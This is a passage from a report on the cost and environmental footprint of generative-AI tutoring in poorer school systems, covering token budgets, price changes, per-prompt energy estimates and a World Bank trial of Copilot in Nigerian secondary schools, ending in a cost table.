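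With the low-cost model, devices are the largest item in the pupils' budget and tokens are 9 per cent of the total. If every pupil had a tablet, devices alone would cost $50 million a year, and the choice of model would matter much less. With the frontier model and shared tablets, tokens become the largest item, at just over half the total. Caching reduces tokens to about a third of the total, still slightly more than the tablets.

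The common advice that hardware is the main cost is right only for cheap models. Where schools already have computers and internet connections, most of the tutor's added cost is tokens and training.

The budget covers only use at school. If pupils were expected to practise at home, many families would have to buy data. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15 per cent of an average person's total budget in poorer countries, and nearly half of what a household in a low-income country has left after buying food. A text tutor uses far less than 5 gigabytes, so an agreement with phone companies not to charge for its data could help these families at little cost.

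### The case for starting with teachers

The World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education*, which summarises the working paper, recommends starting with tools that help teachers plan lessons, give feedback and handle paperwork. These tools need fewer devices and can work where pupils have no access of their own. They also let a ministry see how the technology performs before spending more.

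The example supports the Bank on cost. The teachers-only programme costs less than half as much as the pupils' programme with the same low-cost model. Giving every teacher the frontier model costs less than buying Flash-Lite tokens for every pupil ($0.86 million against $1.15 million). But training costs the same in both programmes, so the total falls by much less than the number of users does. Training is the largest item in the teachers' programme, and cutting it would be a mistake because teachers have to catch the model's errors.

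Google halves its prices for batch work, which it completes later instead of at once. That does not suit a live lesson, but a teacher could order a week's worksheets in the evening and collect them the next morning. The free version of the service has no token charge, but Google uses what people enter there to improve its products, which it says it does not do on the paid plan. This is a good reason to keep pupils' essays off the free version.

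According to *世界银行倡导分阶段部署人工智能教育应用* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 中国教育报, the working paper sets out three phases. In the first, the ministry equips teachers. In the second, it gives tools to pupils in chosen grades, subjects or regions, perhaps where teachers are scarce, and adds infrastructure gradually. In the third, it builds AI into the curriculum, examinations, student services and administration. The phases can overlap. For example, a system that warns officials which pupils may drop out can start early because it does not depend on classrooms being ready.

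The cost of the second phase depends a good deal on how a ministry chooses pupils. Suppose it starts with a tenth of them. If it chooses one grade across the country, all 2,500 schools need a connection, at $3 million a year. If it chooses one region, only 250 schools do, at $300,000 a year. But officials will be tempted to choose a region that already has electricity and good coverage, which could leave the worst-equipped schools waiting for years.

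Mongolia has taken a similar route and is introducing an AI teaching assistant in stages. The World Bank's *Scaling AI in Education Systems* describes the preparation for it, including a common identifier for each student across databases, better data checks and the country's first education quality standards. This work costs money before any teacher uses the assistant, and it would add to the totals in the example.

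Shah (2026), in *AI in education emergencies should start with supporting teachers*, recommends the same order for humanitarian settings, where pupils are even less likely to have devices. But a teachers-first programme does little for a class whose teacher is often absent, and nothing for children out of school.

The programme with the lower cost per pupil may not be better value. In the example, the pupils' programme with Flash-Lite costs 2.3 times as much as the teachers' programme, so it would be better value if it produced more than 2.3 times the learning. A teacher who saves an hour on planning may use it to help weak readers, work a second job or rest, and only the first is likely to raise test scores. The World Bank describes the evidence on cost-effectiveness in poorer countries as very limited. There is therefore a strong case for starting with teachers to limit losses while a ministry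 learns, but a much weaker case that the teachers' tool produces more learning.

### Whether the prices will hold

*Today's AI is Economically Unsustainable for Education*, published in June 2026 on the education technology blog e-Literate, rejects budgets of this kind. It notes that schools work with annual budgets and cannot run losses. Online software suited them because the supplier charged a fixed price and absorbed small changes in its own storage and bandwidth costs. AI costs are larger and vary more, so the supplier must either pass them on or lose money.

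The post adds that investors are subsidising today's prices. It notes that OpenAI does not expect a profit for several years, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from customers who pay by use. If investors lose patience, users of cheap flat-fee plans may face tighter limits or metered bills. As a warning, e-Literate repeats press reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI coding budget by April, and that another company ran up a $500 million bill in a month after forgetting to set a limit. It predicts that schools will mostly get buttons and menus that trigger fixed tasks, instead of a box where pupils can type anything.

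The comparison with Uber is weak because coding agents can process enormous amounts of text for hours without a person, while a tutor has to wait for a child to type. If pupils used Flash-Lite three times as much as planned, the bill would rise from $1.15 million to about $3.5 million. That would be unwelcome to a ministry that spends nearly all its money on salaries, but the total would still be only $2.31 per pupil. The same overrun with Carbon would add $25 million. So e-Literate is right to worry about frontier models and agents, but too pessimistic about simple tutoring with a cheap model.

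The evidence for a subsidy is also incomplete. An AI company can lose money on research and training while making a profit on every token it sells, so its overall losses do not show that list prices are below cost.

Recent prices have moved in both directions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page listed Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 cost 20 per cent less by November. Between those dates, Anthropic cut the price of cached text by three-quarters, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*.

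Google's prices are rising. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 and $10 until a promotion ended on 30 November 2026, when both prices doubled. Google Cloud will also double the prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. Even the cheapest tier has become more expensive. In May 2026, Google listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 and $1.50. At those prices, the pupils' token bill would have been $0.84 million, compared with $1.15 million for its successor.

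The successor is presumably a better model, and Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year suggests that a given level of ability is becoming cheaper despite these increases. A ministry content with today's quality will probably pay less for it in three years, while one that always wants the newest model may not. Both should budget at the standard price. A planner who used Carbon's promotional price in November would have budgeted $6.35 million for a programme that cost $12.7 million a year by December.

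Usage caps are the simplest way to protect the budget. If the ministry caps each pupil's use at $2 a year, a million pupils cannot cost more than $2 million. But the keenest pupils will reach the cap first, perhaps in the week before an examination, and their learning may suffer. A cap counted in tokens is also unfair between languages, since a pupil whose language needs twice as many tokens for the same text can ask only about half as many questions. It would be fairer to count questions and to give each school a shared allowance, so that heavy users can use what others don't.

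A ministry can also send most questions to a cheap model and only the hardest to an expensive one. If 90 per cent of sessions used Flash-Lite and 10 per cent used Carbon, the token bill without caching would be $2.3 million, less than a fifth of what Carbon alone would cost. According to e-Literate, running open-weight Chinese models would help only a little. It would at least make the bill more predictable, because the ministry would pay for machines rather than tokens. A small offline model removes the token charge. Some large buyers can instead negotiate a flat fee, as California State University has done, but that brings back the risk of paying for accounts that nobody uses.

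Because prices change, the World Bank suggests keeping the model separate from the application that pupils and teachers use, so that a ministry can switch to a cheaper or better model. For this to work, the ministry has to own the standing instructions to the model, the curriculum material and the pupils' records. It also needs a set of test questions with known good answers, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Switching will still take weeks of checking, but being able to switch gives the ministry bargaining power with its supplier.

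The Bank also recommends pay-as-you-go contracts, although in its account of the three periods it identifies unpredictable bills as the weakness of paying by use. Its advice is consistent only if the contracts cap the bill. The Bank also suggests paying suppliers by results, which protects the ministry better, but somebody has to measure the results, and suppliers will charge for taking on the risk. It suggests helping to pay the bill with universal service funds, which many governments fill with a levy on telecoms companies to extend phone and internet coverage. Spending this money on cloud computing could leave less for connecting schools that have no internet.

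### Compared with hiring teachers

The World Bank wants ministries to compare AI costs with the cost of carrying on as they are. It estimates that sub-Saharan Africa would have to spend an additional $6.4 billion a year on primary teachers and $38.7 billion on secondary teachers by 2030 to meet the UN's education goal. The region has roughly 250 million primary and secondary pupils. The Flash-Lite programme in the example costs $13 per pupil, so an AI tutor for all of them would cost about $3.3 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the additional $45.1 billion for teachers.

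The region would need most of the additional teachers even if every pupil had an AI tutor, though AI looks much cheaper. A teacher supervises a room of children, notices who is hungry or has stopped coming, and makes pupils work when they don't want to. A tutor on a shared tablet gives each pupil perhaps an hour and a half of practice a week, and somebody still has to watch the class.

A more useful comparison is with what else the same money could buy in one country. If a teacher costs $3,000 a year, the $13 million for the pupils' programme would pay for about 4,300 more teachers and cut the average class from 40 pupils to 34. The $5.6 million for the teachers' programme would pay for about 1,900 and cut it to 37. Such small reductions, in classes that remain large, probably do not raise test scores much, so an AI tool would not need to raise them much to do as well.

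A ministry should also weigh generative AI against other cheap ways to improve teaching, such as printed lesson guides, regular coaching visits or grouping pupils by what they can already do. None of these needs a network connection or a payment in dollars. The Bank recommends that governments and donors fund pilots that record both the total cost of ownership and the learning gains. A ministry would learn more from these pilots if some schools received the guides or the coaching instead, at the same cost per pupil.

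## The footprint of a prompt: Google's measurement and what it means for a school

When a ministry rents a model, the provider pays for the electricity and recovers the cost through the price of tokens, so neither the ministry nor its schools can see how much power the model uses. For years outsiders could only estimate how much energy a prompt took. In August 2025 Google published a measurement from its own machines. A typical text prompt to Gemini, its chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused 0.03 grams of CO₂ equivalent. That much electricity would run a 30-watt laptop for 29 seconds.

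### How Google got its figure

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, explain the method. They listed every model behind the Gemini app, including small ones that sort and route prompts, and identified the machines running each model. They measured the power those machines drew, added it up over a day or longer, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The published figure is for May 2025.

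The AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh. The ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion used 0.02 Wh. Many earlier studies counted only the chips, often on fully loaded machines. Measured that way, Google's figure would be 0.10 Wh.

Google's measurement is thorough about what happens inside the data centre, but it leaves out training, data storage, the network, the pupil's device and the water that power stations use. It covers only text, not images or video. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google also does not precisely define a "prompt".

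Leaving out training matters most for models with few users. Training the larger Apertus model took about 5 million kWh. Spread over a billion answers, that would add 5 Wh to each, about 20 times Google's figure. Over 100 billion answers it would add only 0.05 Wh.

### Why the median and clean-power contracts lower it

Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and found the one that served the middle prompt. It published that model's average as the median, without ranking individual prompts.

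In an invented example, 60 of 100 prompts go to a light model at 0.2 Wh each, 30 to a larger one at 1 Wh, and 10 to a reasoning model at 8 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 1.2 Wh, and the ten reasoning prompts use about two-thirds of the energy. In the same way, Google's data include long reasoning, but it has almost no effect on the median Google reports.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, or prompts to little-used models, would distort the mean. The median is a reasonable measure of what one ordinary prompt uses, but to calculate its total consumption a school needs the mean, which Google did not publish.

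Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimate that multiplying the energy figure for a typical prompt by the number of prompts users type would understate a university's electricity use by a factor of about 3.4. They modelled six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four plausible designs of large model, and found that the heaviest 10 per cent of requests used about 60 per cent of the electricity. One typed prompt can also set off several hidden requests, for example when the software searches documents before it answers. The researchers assumed the mix of requests, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

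Google's contracts for clean power reduce the carbon figure but not the energy figure. In 2024 the grids that supply its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh. Google subtracts the clean electricity it has paid for, which leaves 94 grams. It then adds about 0.010 grams per prompt, mainly for making the hardware:

With clean-power contracts: 0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh + 0.010 g = 0.033 g

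With local grids: 0.24 Wh × 345 g/kWh + 0.010 g = 0.093 g

The second figure is nearly three times the first. Greenhouse-gas accounting rules allow both methods. The contracts can pay for wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built, and Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists agreements signed in 2025 for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy. But a company's clean-energy purchases can match its electricity use over a year even if a data centre runs on gas at night.

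The figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of better models. That implies the median prompt used nearly 8 Wh in May 2024.

### Newer estimates and a second developer's study

More recent work supports Google's figure for short answers. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them so that they all count the chips, the rest of the server and the building's overhead. The adjusted estimate for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. Five independent estimates for the standard versions of commercial chatbots differ by a factor of only 1.8.

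Estimates agree much less for more demanding prompts. Bahi estimates that a question about a long document uses 2.9 Wh and a reasoning answer 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Direct measurements suggest a smaller difference when the model stays the same. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares 44 pairs of set-ups with reasoning switched on and off, and finds that reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7. Small models can also use a lot of energy. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters used about 1 Wh per prompt on a consumer graphics card, four times Google's median. It wrote nearly 2,000 tokens per prompt, many of them reasoning. A model with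 half a billion parameters that did not use reasoning needed 0.03 Wh.

The French developer Mistral commissioned a life-cycle study, which follows a product from manufacture to use. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a 400-token reply from its Large 2 model causes emissions of 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water.

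Mistral's carbon figure per reply is about 35 times Google's. Mistral uses local-grid emissions, and when Google's figure is calculated the same way, Mistral's is still about 12 times as high. Mistral also counts more of the supply chain, though it had to approximate the impact of making the chips. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models. Mistral finds that impact rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, and Google's median prompt may well have gone to a small one.

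### Carbon, water and land

In June 2026 the United Nations University's water institute published the broadest of these assessments, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026). It takes an estimate of electricity use and multiplies it by the carbon emitted and the water and land used to generate each unit. Its totals imply world averages of about 420 grams of CO₂ equivalent, 10 litres of water and 155 square centimetres of land per kWh.

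Electricity with a smaller carbon footprint can have larger water and land footprints. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts carbon by 72 per cent on average, but bioenergy needs more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land. Brazil's grid, which relies on hydropower, emits 77 per cent less carbon than the world average but has nearly three times the average water and land footprints. A school that asks its supplier only about carbon could end up favouring a data centre whose power puts more strain on a dry region.

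Google leaves out the water used to generate electricity. At an average of 10 litres per kWh, that would be 2.4 millilitres for its median prompt, nine times the cooling water. The average is high partly because of hydropower and bioenergy. The United States, which has nearly half the world's data centres, is among the places where the figure is 43 to 66 per cent lower, so 0.8 to 1.4 millilitres would be more realistic there. Aczel and colleagues leave out the water that cools the data centre.

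| Estimate | Energy | CO₂ equivalent | Water | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Clean-power contracts, cooling water only |
| The same prompt, recalculated | 0.24 Wh | 0.09 g | 2.7 mL | Local grids, cooling water plus world-average water for generation |
| Aczel and colleagues, average text prompt | 0.42 Wh | 0.18 g | 4.2 mL | World-average grid, water for generation only |
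| Mistral AI, 400-token reply | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Local grids, supply chain included |

Aczel and colleagues often convert their totals into the needs of people in sub-Saharan Africa. For example, the electricity that data centres used in 2025 would supply the region's homes for about two and a half years. The comparison shows how unequal electricity use is, but power saved in Virginia would not reach a village in Malawi, which needs its own power stations and lines.

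### What a class would use

The mathematics trial in Sierra Leone gives real numbers for a school. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that 871 pupils, who mostly worked in pairs, exchanged 113,344 messages with the chatbot. About half of the messages were replies from the model:

56,672 replies × 0.24 Wh = 13.6 kWh

13.6 kWh ÷ 871 pupils = 15.6 Wh per pupil

That is 65 replies per pupil over the whole trial, and enough energy per pupil to boil about 150 millilitres of water. But the pupils used Google's Pro models, which are larger than the one behind a typical prompt and reason before they answer. Nobody has published those models' energy use, so the table also shows the figure multiplied by 10 and by 40. Bahi estimates that a reasoning answer uses about 20 times Google's median, though the top of the range is more than 140 times.

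| | Google's median | 10 times | 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per reply | 0.24 Wh | 2.4 Wh | 9.6 Wh |
| Energy for the trial | 13.6 kWh | 136 kWh | 544 kWh |
| Energy per pupil | 16 Wh | 156 Wh | 625 Wh |
| CO₂ equivalent per pupil, clean-power contracts | 2 g | 21 g | 86 g |
| CO₂ equivalent per pupil, local grids | 6 g | 60 g | 242 g |
| Water per pupil, cooling only | 17 mL | 170 mL | 680 mL |
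| Water per pupil, cooling and generation | 170 mL | 1.7 L | 6.9 L |

The pupils' devices also used electricity. Classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, and two pupils shared each device, so each pupil accounted for about 7.5 hours of its running time. At an assumed 5 watts, a tablet would use about 38 Wh per pupil. A desktop computer and its screen, at an assumed 80 watts, would use about 600 Wh.

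With tablets, the data centre used less than half as much electricity as the devices if each prompt used Google's median amount of energy, about four times as much at 10 times the median, and 17 times as much at 40 times the median. With desktops, the data centre used more than the devices only at 40 times the median, and then only slightly. A school that runs on solar panels has to power only the devices, and choosing tablets over desktops would save it 560 Wh per pupil.

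Making the device probably matters more for the climate than either. If manufacturing a tablet emits 80 kg of CO₂ equivalent and two pupils share it for three years, each pupil's share is about 13 kg a year. Even if each prompt used 40 times the energy of Google's median prompt, a year of lessons at the trial's pace would add only about 1 kg on local grids. Making the tablets last a fourth year would cut each pupil's share to 10 kg a year, so a ministry would avoid more emissions that way than by switching to a lighter AI model.

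The million-pupil programme costed earlier would need a billion replies a year. These would use 240,000 kWh at Google's median and 9.6 million kWh at 40 times the median. The higher figure is nearly twice the energy used to train the larger Apertus model. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost between $24,000 and $960,000, compared with a token bill of $1.15 million to $12.7 million, depending on the model. Electricity is thus a small part of the price, but a ministry that picks the cheaper model will usually also get the one that uses less electricity.

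### A calculator for school districts

Seth Hunter, who studies education policy at George Mason University in Virginia, built a free online calculator that district officials can use for these sums. George Mason University's *Education Leadership Faculty Develops Interactive Tool to Measure Carbon Footprint* (2026) lists the inputs: the number of pupils, the number expected to use AI, their daily queries, the type of model and the local carbon intensity of electricity. The calculator estimates the energy and emissions that AI adds to pupils' existing online activity, and converts them into miles driven or phones charged. It also projects emissions to 2031. The original version assumed that teachers' use of AI in lessons would grow by 15 per cent a year, which doubles the total in five years.

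The second version of *AI's Environmental Footprint Awareness Tool for Educators*, which Hunter released in September 2026, estimates that a standard query uses about as much energy as a web search, a sixth of what the first version assumed. A reasoning query can use more than a hundred times as much. Hunter concludes that the choice of model matters more than the number of questions, and advises districts to specify the model in their contracts.

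How far this advice holds depends on that ratio. If 5,000 pupils in a district each ask five questions a day for 180 days, at 0.3 Wh per question, they use 1,350 kWh a year. If a tenth of the questions go to a reasoning model that uses 100 times as much energy, the total rises to about 14,700 kWh. If the reasoning model uses only 3.7 times as much, as in the tests of open-weight models, the total rises to about 1,700 kWh. In that case, asking fewer questions would save about as much as changing the model.

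The calculator omits training, hardware manufacture and water, and Hunter describes its results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The university suggests in its announcement that the calculator can help districts struggling with electricity costs. That is misleading for a remote chatbot, since the provider pays for the data centre's electricity. Still, the calculator usefully leads officials to ask vendors whether a model with less reasoning could do the job.

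### What researchers report

Researchers who build AI tools for schools rarely publish this information. For *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*, Eimler, Erle and colleagues (2026) read all 396 papers from the 2025 conference on Artificial Intelligence in Education. They found that 257 used large language models, most often as tutors or assistants that talk directly to a learner. Only 85 gave any details of computing costs, and some of those may have given only the type of hardware or the running time. Sustainability was mentioned in 57, sometimes only in passing.

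Eimler and colleagues propose that every paper state its carbon emissions near the top. For a tutor, they suggest reporting emissions per student per minute of use. Researchers who run a model on their own computer can use CodeCarbon, a free program that estimates emissions from the power the computer's components draw. It usually underestimates energy by about 20 per cent because it leaves out cooling and losses in the power supply. The team wrote an add-on that corrects for these, with a larger correction for machines that sit mostly idle.

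For commercial models, whose hardware nobody outside can measure, they suggest a formula:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are called active parameters. Eimler and colleagues assume 100 billion active parameters for a leading model and 30 billion for a fast one, and two trillion operations per joule. The ten-question tutoring session costed earlier involved 23,750 tokens, which would take the leading model 4.75 × 10¹⁵ operations. At 3,600 joules per watt-hour, that comes to 0.66 Wh, or 0.07 Wh per answer.

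That is little more than a quarter of Google's median, even though the formula assumes a leading model. The figure is probably lower because the method assumes that chips run near their top speed and treats all tokens alike, although writing a token usually takes more energy than reading one. The formula is useful for comparing two versions of a tutor, but it probably underestimates a school's total. It also leaves out water, as Eimler and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that conferences could require such figures with submissions, which would probably make more difference than the choice of formula.

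### The environmental objection and the reply

Critics argue that education authorities have ignored AI's environmental impact. *The environmental ethics of Generative AI*, a blog post from the British Educational Research Association, notes that England's official guidance on generative AI in education covers intellectual property and product safety but not environmental impact. The post recommends "frugal AI", which means using AI less and not by default. Jisc, the UK's digital agency for colleges and universities, has addressed the issue in new guidance for post-16 education, written with a sustainability association. Jisc's *AI and Environmental Sustainability* points to this guidance and reports that some staff and students resist using AI tools on environmental grounds.

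Critics are mainly concerned about AI's total consumption. When Google compared its median prompt with nine seconds of television, the technology site The Decoder called it "classic PR", because the real impact comes from billions of prompts a day. Aczel and colleagues expect data centres' electricity use to rise from 448 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kWh) in 2025 to 945 in 2030. If AI's share of that use grows from about 20 to 40 per cent, as some projections suggest, the electricity used by AI would quadruple. The researchers warn of a rebound effect, in which efficiency makes AI cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

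Data centres also burden the places where they are built. In Ireland, they took 21 per cent of metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and the grid operator has paused new connections around Dublin until 2028. A Microsoft site in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water during a severe drought in 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. In Virginia, a coal-fired power station will stay open until 2045 as demand from data centres grows.

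Defenders reply that one learner's AI use takes little energy compared with everything else a school or university runs. Garland and Heneghan estimate that an Australian university with 20,000 students uses 17.3 megawatt-hours a year for AI, or 0.87 kWh per student, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours. Assuming the university's buildings use 500 kWh of electricity per student a year, which is probably low, AI adds less than 0.2 per cent, which is less than the university would save by turning down the air conditioning slightly.

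This reply is convincing for ordinary chat but weaker for reasoning models. If a billion learners each asked 20 questions a day for a year, they would use about 2.5 TWh at Bahi's 0.34 Wh per question, less than 3 per cent of what AI used in 2025. At 4.7 Wh per question, they would use about 34 TWh, more than a third of AI's 2025 total. In Garland and Heneghan's high-use scenario for 2030, which assumes more reasoning and more autonomous software agents, the university's demand rises to 287 megawatt-hours, or about 14 kWh per student.

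Pupils' time limits the rebound effect in classrooms, because a child can read only so many answers in a lesson. Software that marks every essay three times or writes a new worksheet for each pupil overnight has no such limit. A school that wants to contain its footprint should therefore look first at automated jobs, then at which model is the default, and finally at how many questions pupils ask.

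### Facts and boundaries

Researchers have largely settled how much energy an ordinary chat answer uses, but old numbers remain in teaching material. The Open University's *Sustainability of Generative AI* (2025) tells students that a ChatGPT prompt uses 2.9 Wh and causes 2.2 grams of emissions, so that 250 queries emit almost as much as a ten-minute drive. With Google's figures, 250 prompts cause about 8 grams of emissions, or 23 grams based on local grids, compared with 560 for the drive. BERA's statement that ChatGPT uses up to 30 times as much energy as a web search conflicts with Hunter's estimate that the two are now roughly equal.

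How much energy reasoning uses is also a factual question, but estimates still range from about 4 to more than 100 times the energy of an ordinary reply. They differ partly because some compare one model in two modes and others compare two different models. Whether efficiency gains increase total use is a factual question too, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the same years without those gains.

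Any estimate of a prompt's footprint depends on choices that measurement cannot settle, such as whether to subtract the clean power Google pays for and whether to count water that evaporates from a hydroelectric reservoir. A school mainly needs to make these choices consistently. A university that counts its own solar contracts when it reports emissions from its buildings should treat Google's contracts the same way. It should also not compare an AI figure that includes making the hardware with a heating figure that leaves out making the boiler.

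Another boundary question is how much responsibility a school bears for the growth of data centres. Its extra prompts will hardly ever cause anyone to build one, but the demand that does comes from many such small users. Jisc argues that a negligible individual impact does not excuse people from doing what they can. Schools have more influence as buyers than as users, and Garland and Heneghan want institutions to seek energy figures for each type of task when they buy AI services. A district could ask for the mean as well as the median, since its total energy use depends on the mean.

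## Nigeria: an after-school programme with a free chatbot

The ministry budgets in the earlier example used assumed prices and did not show how much pupils would learn. A World Bank team measured both costs and learning in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, in June and July 2024. For six weeks, secondary pupils stayed after school to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains at a cost of $48 per pupil. Others have equated these gains with nearly two years of schooling.

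### Twelve afternoons in the computer lab

The team chose nine public schools that had a room for computers. Pupils in the first year of senior secondary school, typically aged 15, had ten days to sign up, and 52 per cent did. A lottery gave 657 of them a place. The other 671 formed a control group, which had only its normal lessons.

Pupils with a place could attend two 90-minute sessions a week, in groups of about 30, with two pupils to a computer. Each session covered a topic from that week's English lessons, such as synonyms or argumentative essays. Pupils began with a long prepared prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor, ask questions and wait for the answers. Copilot was to give a hint after a first wrong answer and could explain the solution only after a second. The pupils then continued as they liked, while a teacher walked around, kept them on the topic and warned them about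 false answers. About 45 teachers had attended a three-day training course. Some of them normally taught chemistry or mathematics, according to a talk by the researchers at the World Bank (2025).

The labs had no internet connection before the project, and many had no computers, so the World Bank donated more than 200 of its old ones. Many pupils had never used a computer. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots in Nigeria* reports that pupils spent much of the first weeks setting up email and Copilot accounts, and that power and internet cuts interrupted later sessions. Average attendance was 72 per cent, or about 13 hours per pupil.

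### What the pupils gained

When the sessions ended, both groups sat a multiple-choice test on paper, mostly on English, with the rest on AI and basic digital skills. Pupils given a place scored 0.24 SD higher in English (the abstract gives 0.23) and 0.31 SD higher overall. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include pupils who rarely came. The English result matters more to a ministry, because the overall score includes knowledge of AI, which the control group had no lessons in.

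The pupils also scored 0.21 SD higher in their school's own English exam. The researchers did not write that exam, and it covered the whole year's work, so the programme probably did more than coach pupils for one test. But the pupils sat it on 12 July, the day after the last session, so it does not show whether the gains lasted.

Of the pupils with a place, 36 per cent missed the researchers' test, as did 50 per cent of the control group. If the absentees in one group were unusually strong or weak, the comparison would be misleading. The team checked for this by giving more weight to test-takers who resembled the absentees in sex, school and earlier marks.

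| Effect in SD | Main estimate | Adjusted for absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| School's English exam | 0.21 | 0.13 |

De Simone and colleagues describe the effects as largely unchanged. That is fair for the overall score, but the effect on the school exam falls by about a third.

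They also used Lee bounds, a method that estimates a worst and a best case by dropping the highest or lowest scorers from the group with better turnout until the two turnouts match. This put the English effect between 0.20 and 0.24 SD, a surprisingly narrow range. Based on the turnout figures, the method should drop about 22 per cent of the test-takers who had a place. If scores follow a bell curve, dropping the top 22 per cent lowers a group's average by nearly 0.4 SD, which would eliminate the whole effect in the worst case. The team narrowed the range by using information on pupils' schools, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

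San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every statistical result. Their check rules out copying errors, but they did not assess the methods. The data and code are public in the team's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), so other researchers can recalculate the bounds.

The result also depends heavily on one school. Without Idia College, which had about a third of the pupils, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is only weakly significant. Leaving out any other school gives between 0.29 and 0.36 SD. De Simone and colleagues reply that losing such a large school makes an effect harder to detect, which explains why the estimate becomes less precise but not why it halves. The figures imply an effect of roughly 0.6 SD at Idia, about four times the average elsewhere, and the researchers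 do not explain what was different there. A ministry planning for other schools would be wise to expect an effect closer to 0.16 SD.

### Who gained most

The programme's estimated effect on overall scores was 0.38 SD for girls and about zero for boys. However, only about a fifth of the pupils were boys, and the researchers warn that a girls-only school with low earlier marks influenced the result. María Barron, one of the researchers, suggested in the World Bank talk that girls may have felt freer to ask a machine a question than to ask a teacher, but the team has not interviewed pupils to find out.

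Pupils who already did well gained more. A pupil whose earlier exam mark was 1 SD above average gained about 0.46 SD, and one whose mark was 1 SD below gained about 0.16 SD. Pupils from better-off homes, as measured by an index of household goods, internet access, study space and parents' education, also gained more. In Ghana, by contrast, the tutor Rori helped weaker pupils most. De Simone and colleagues think poorer pupils lost time learning to use a computer. Pupils with lower marks or from poorer families also came to fewer sessions. So the programme probably widened the gap in results in these schools, even though weaker pupils also benefited.

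### Was it the chatbot?

The trial compares a whole package with a control group that received no extra English. Besides Copilot, the package included about 13 hours of practice, a teacher in the room, a partner, a lesson guide, and free snacks and meals. Twelve afternoons with printed exercises might have produced some or most of the gain.

In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, members of the team acknowledge that they cannot isolate the chatbot's effect, but they believe it was central. They point out that other tutoring programmes in the region tend to have much smaller effects, especially after school and with older pupils, even though they often have smaller groups and more hours. The working paper adds that human tutoring achieves little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and that the teachers in Benin City did not teach directly.

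This is a good argument against the idea that the teachers' presence produced the gains. It is a weaker argument against the idea that printed exercises could have produced them, since those would also have given pupils 13 hours of practice on the tested topics. De Simone and colleagues recommend that a future trial include a group tutored by teachers without technology. A group given exercises and an answer key would be cheaper to run and just as informative.

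A British trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), did compare AI with human tutors. The 165 pupils, from five secondary schools, got help with mathematics by text chat. Those with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with only human tutors. This makes it more plausible that Copilot was useful in itself. But few Nigerian schools could afford human tutors, so the comparison does not show whether AI is better than the cheap alternatives a ministry there could buy.

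The researchers also argue that their estimates are too low. Some control pupils attended the early sessions because teachers were reluctant to turn them away, and pupils in the programme may have shared what they learned with classmates in the control group. Both would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

### Where the $48 went

De Simone and colleagues divide the budget by the 657 pupils who won a place. They also estimate the cost of running the programme for four quarters.

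| Cost in dollars | Six weeks | Per pupil | Four quarters | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content development | 9,900 | 15.07 | 27,900 | 42.47 |
| Other fixed costs | 3,840 | 5.84 | 3,840 | 5.84 |
| Teacher training | 5,400 | 8.22 | 5,400 | 8.22 |
| Benefits for pupils | 4,844 | 7.37 | 16,559 | 25.20 |
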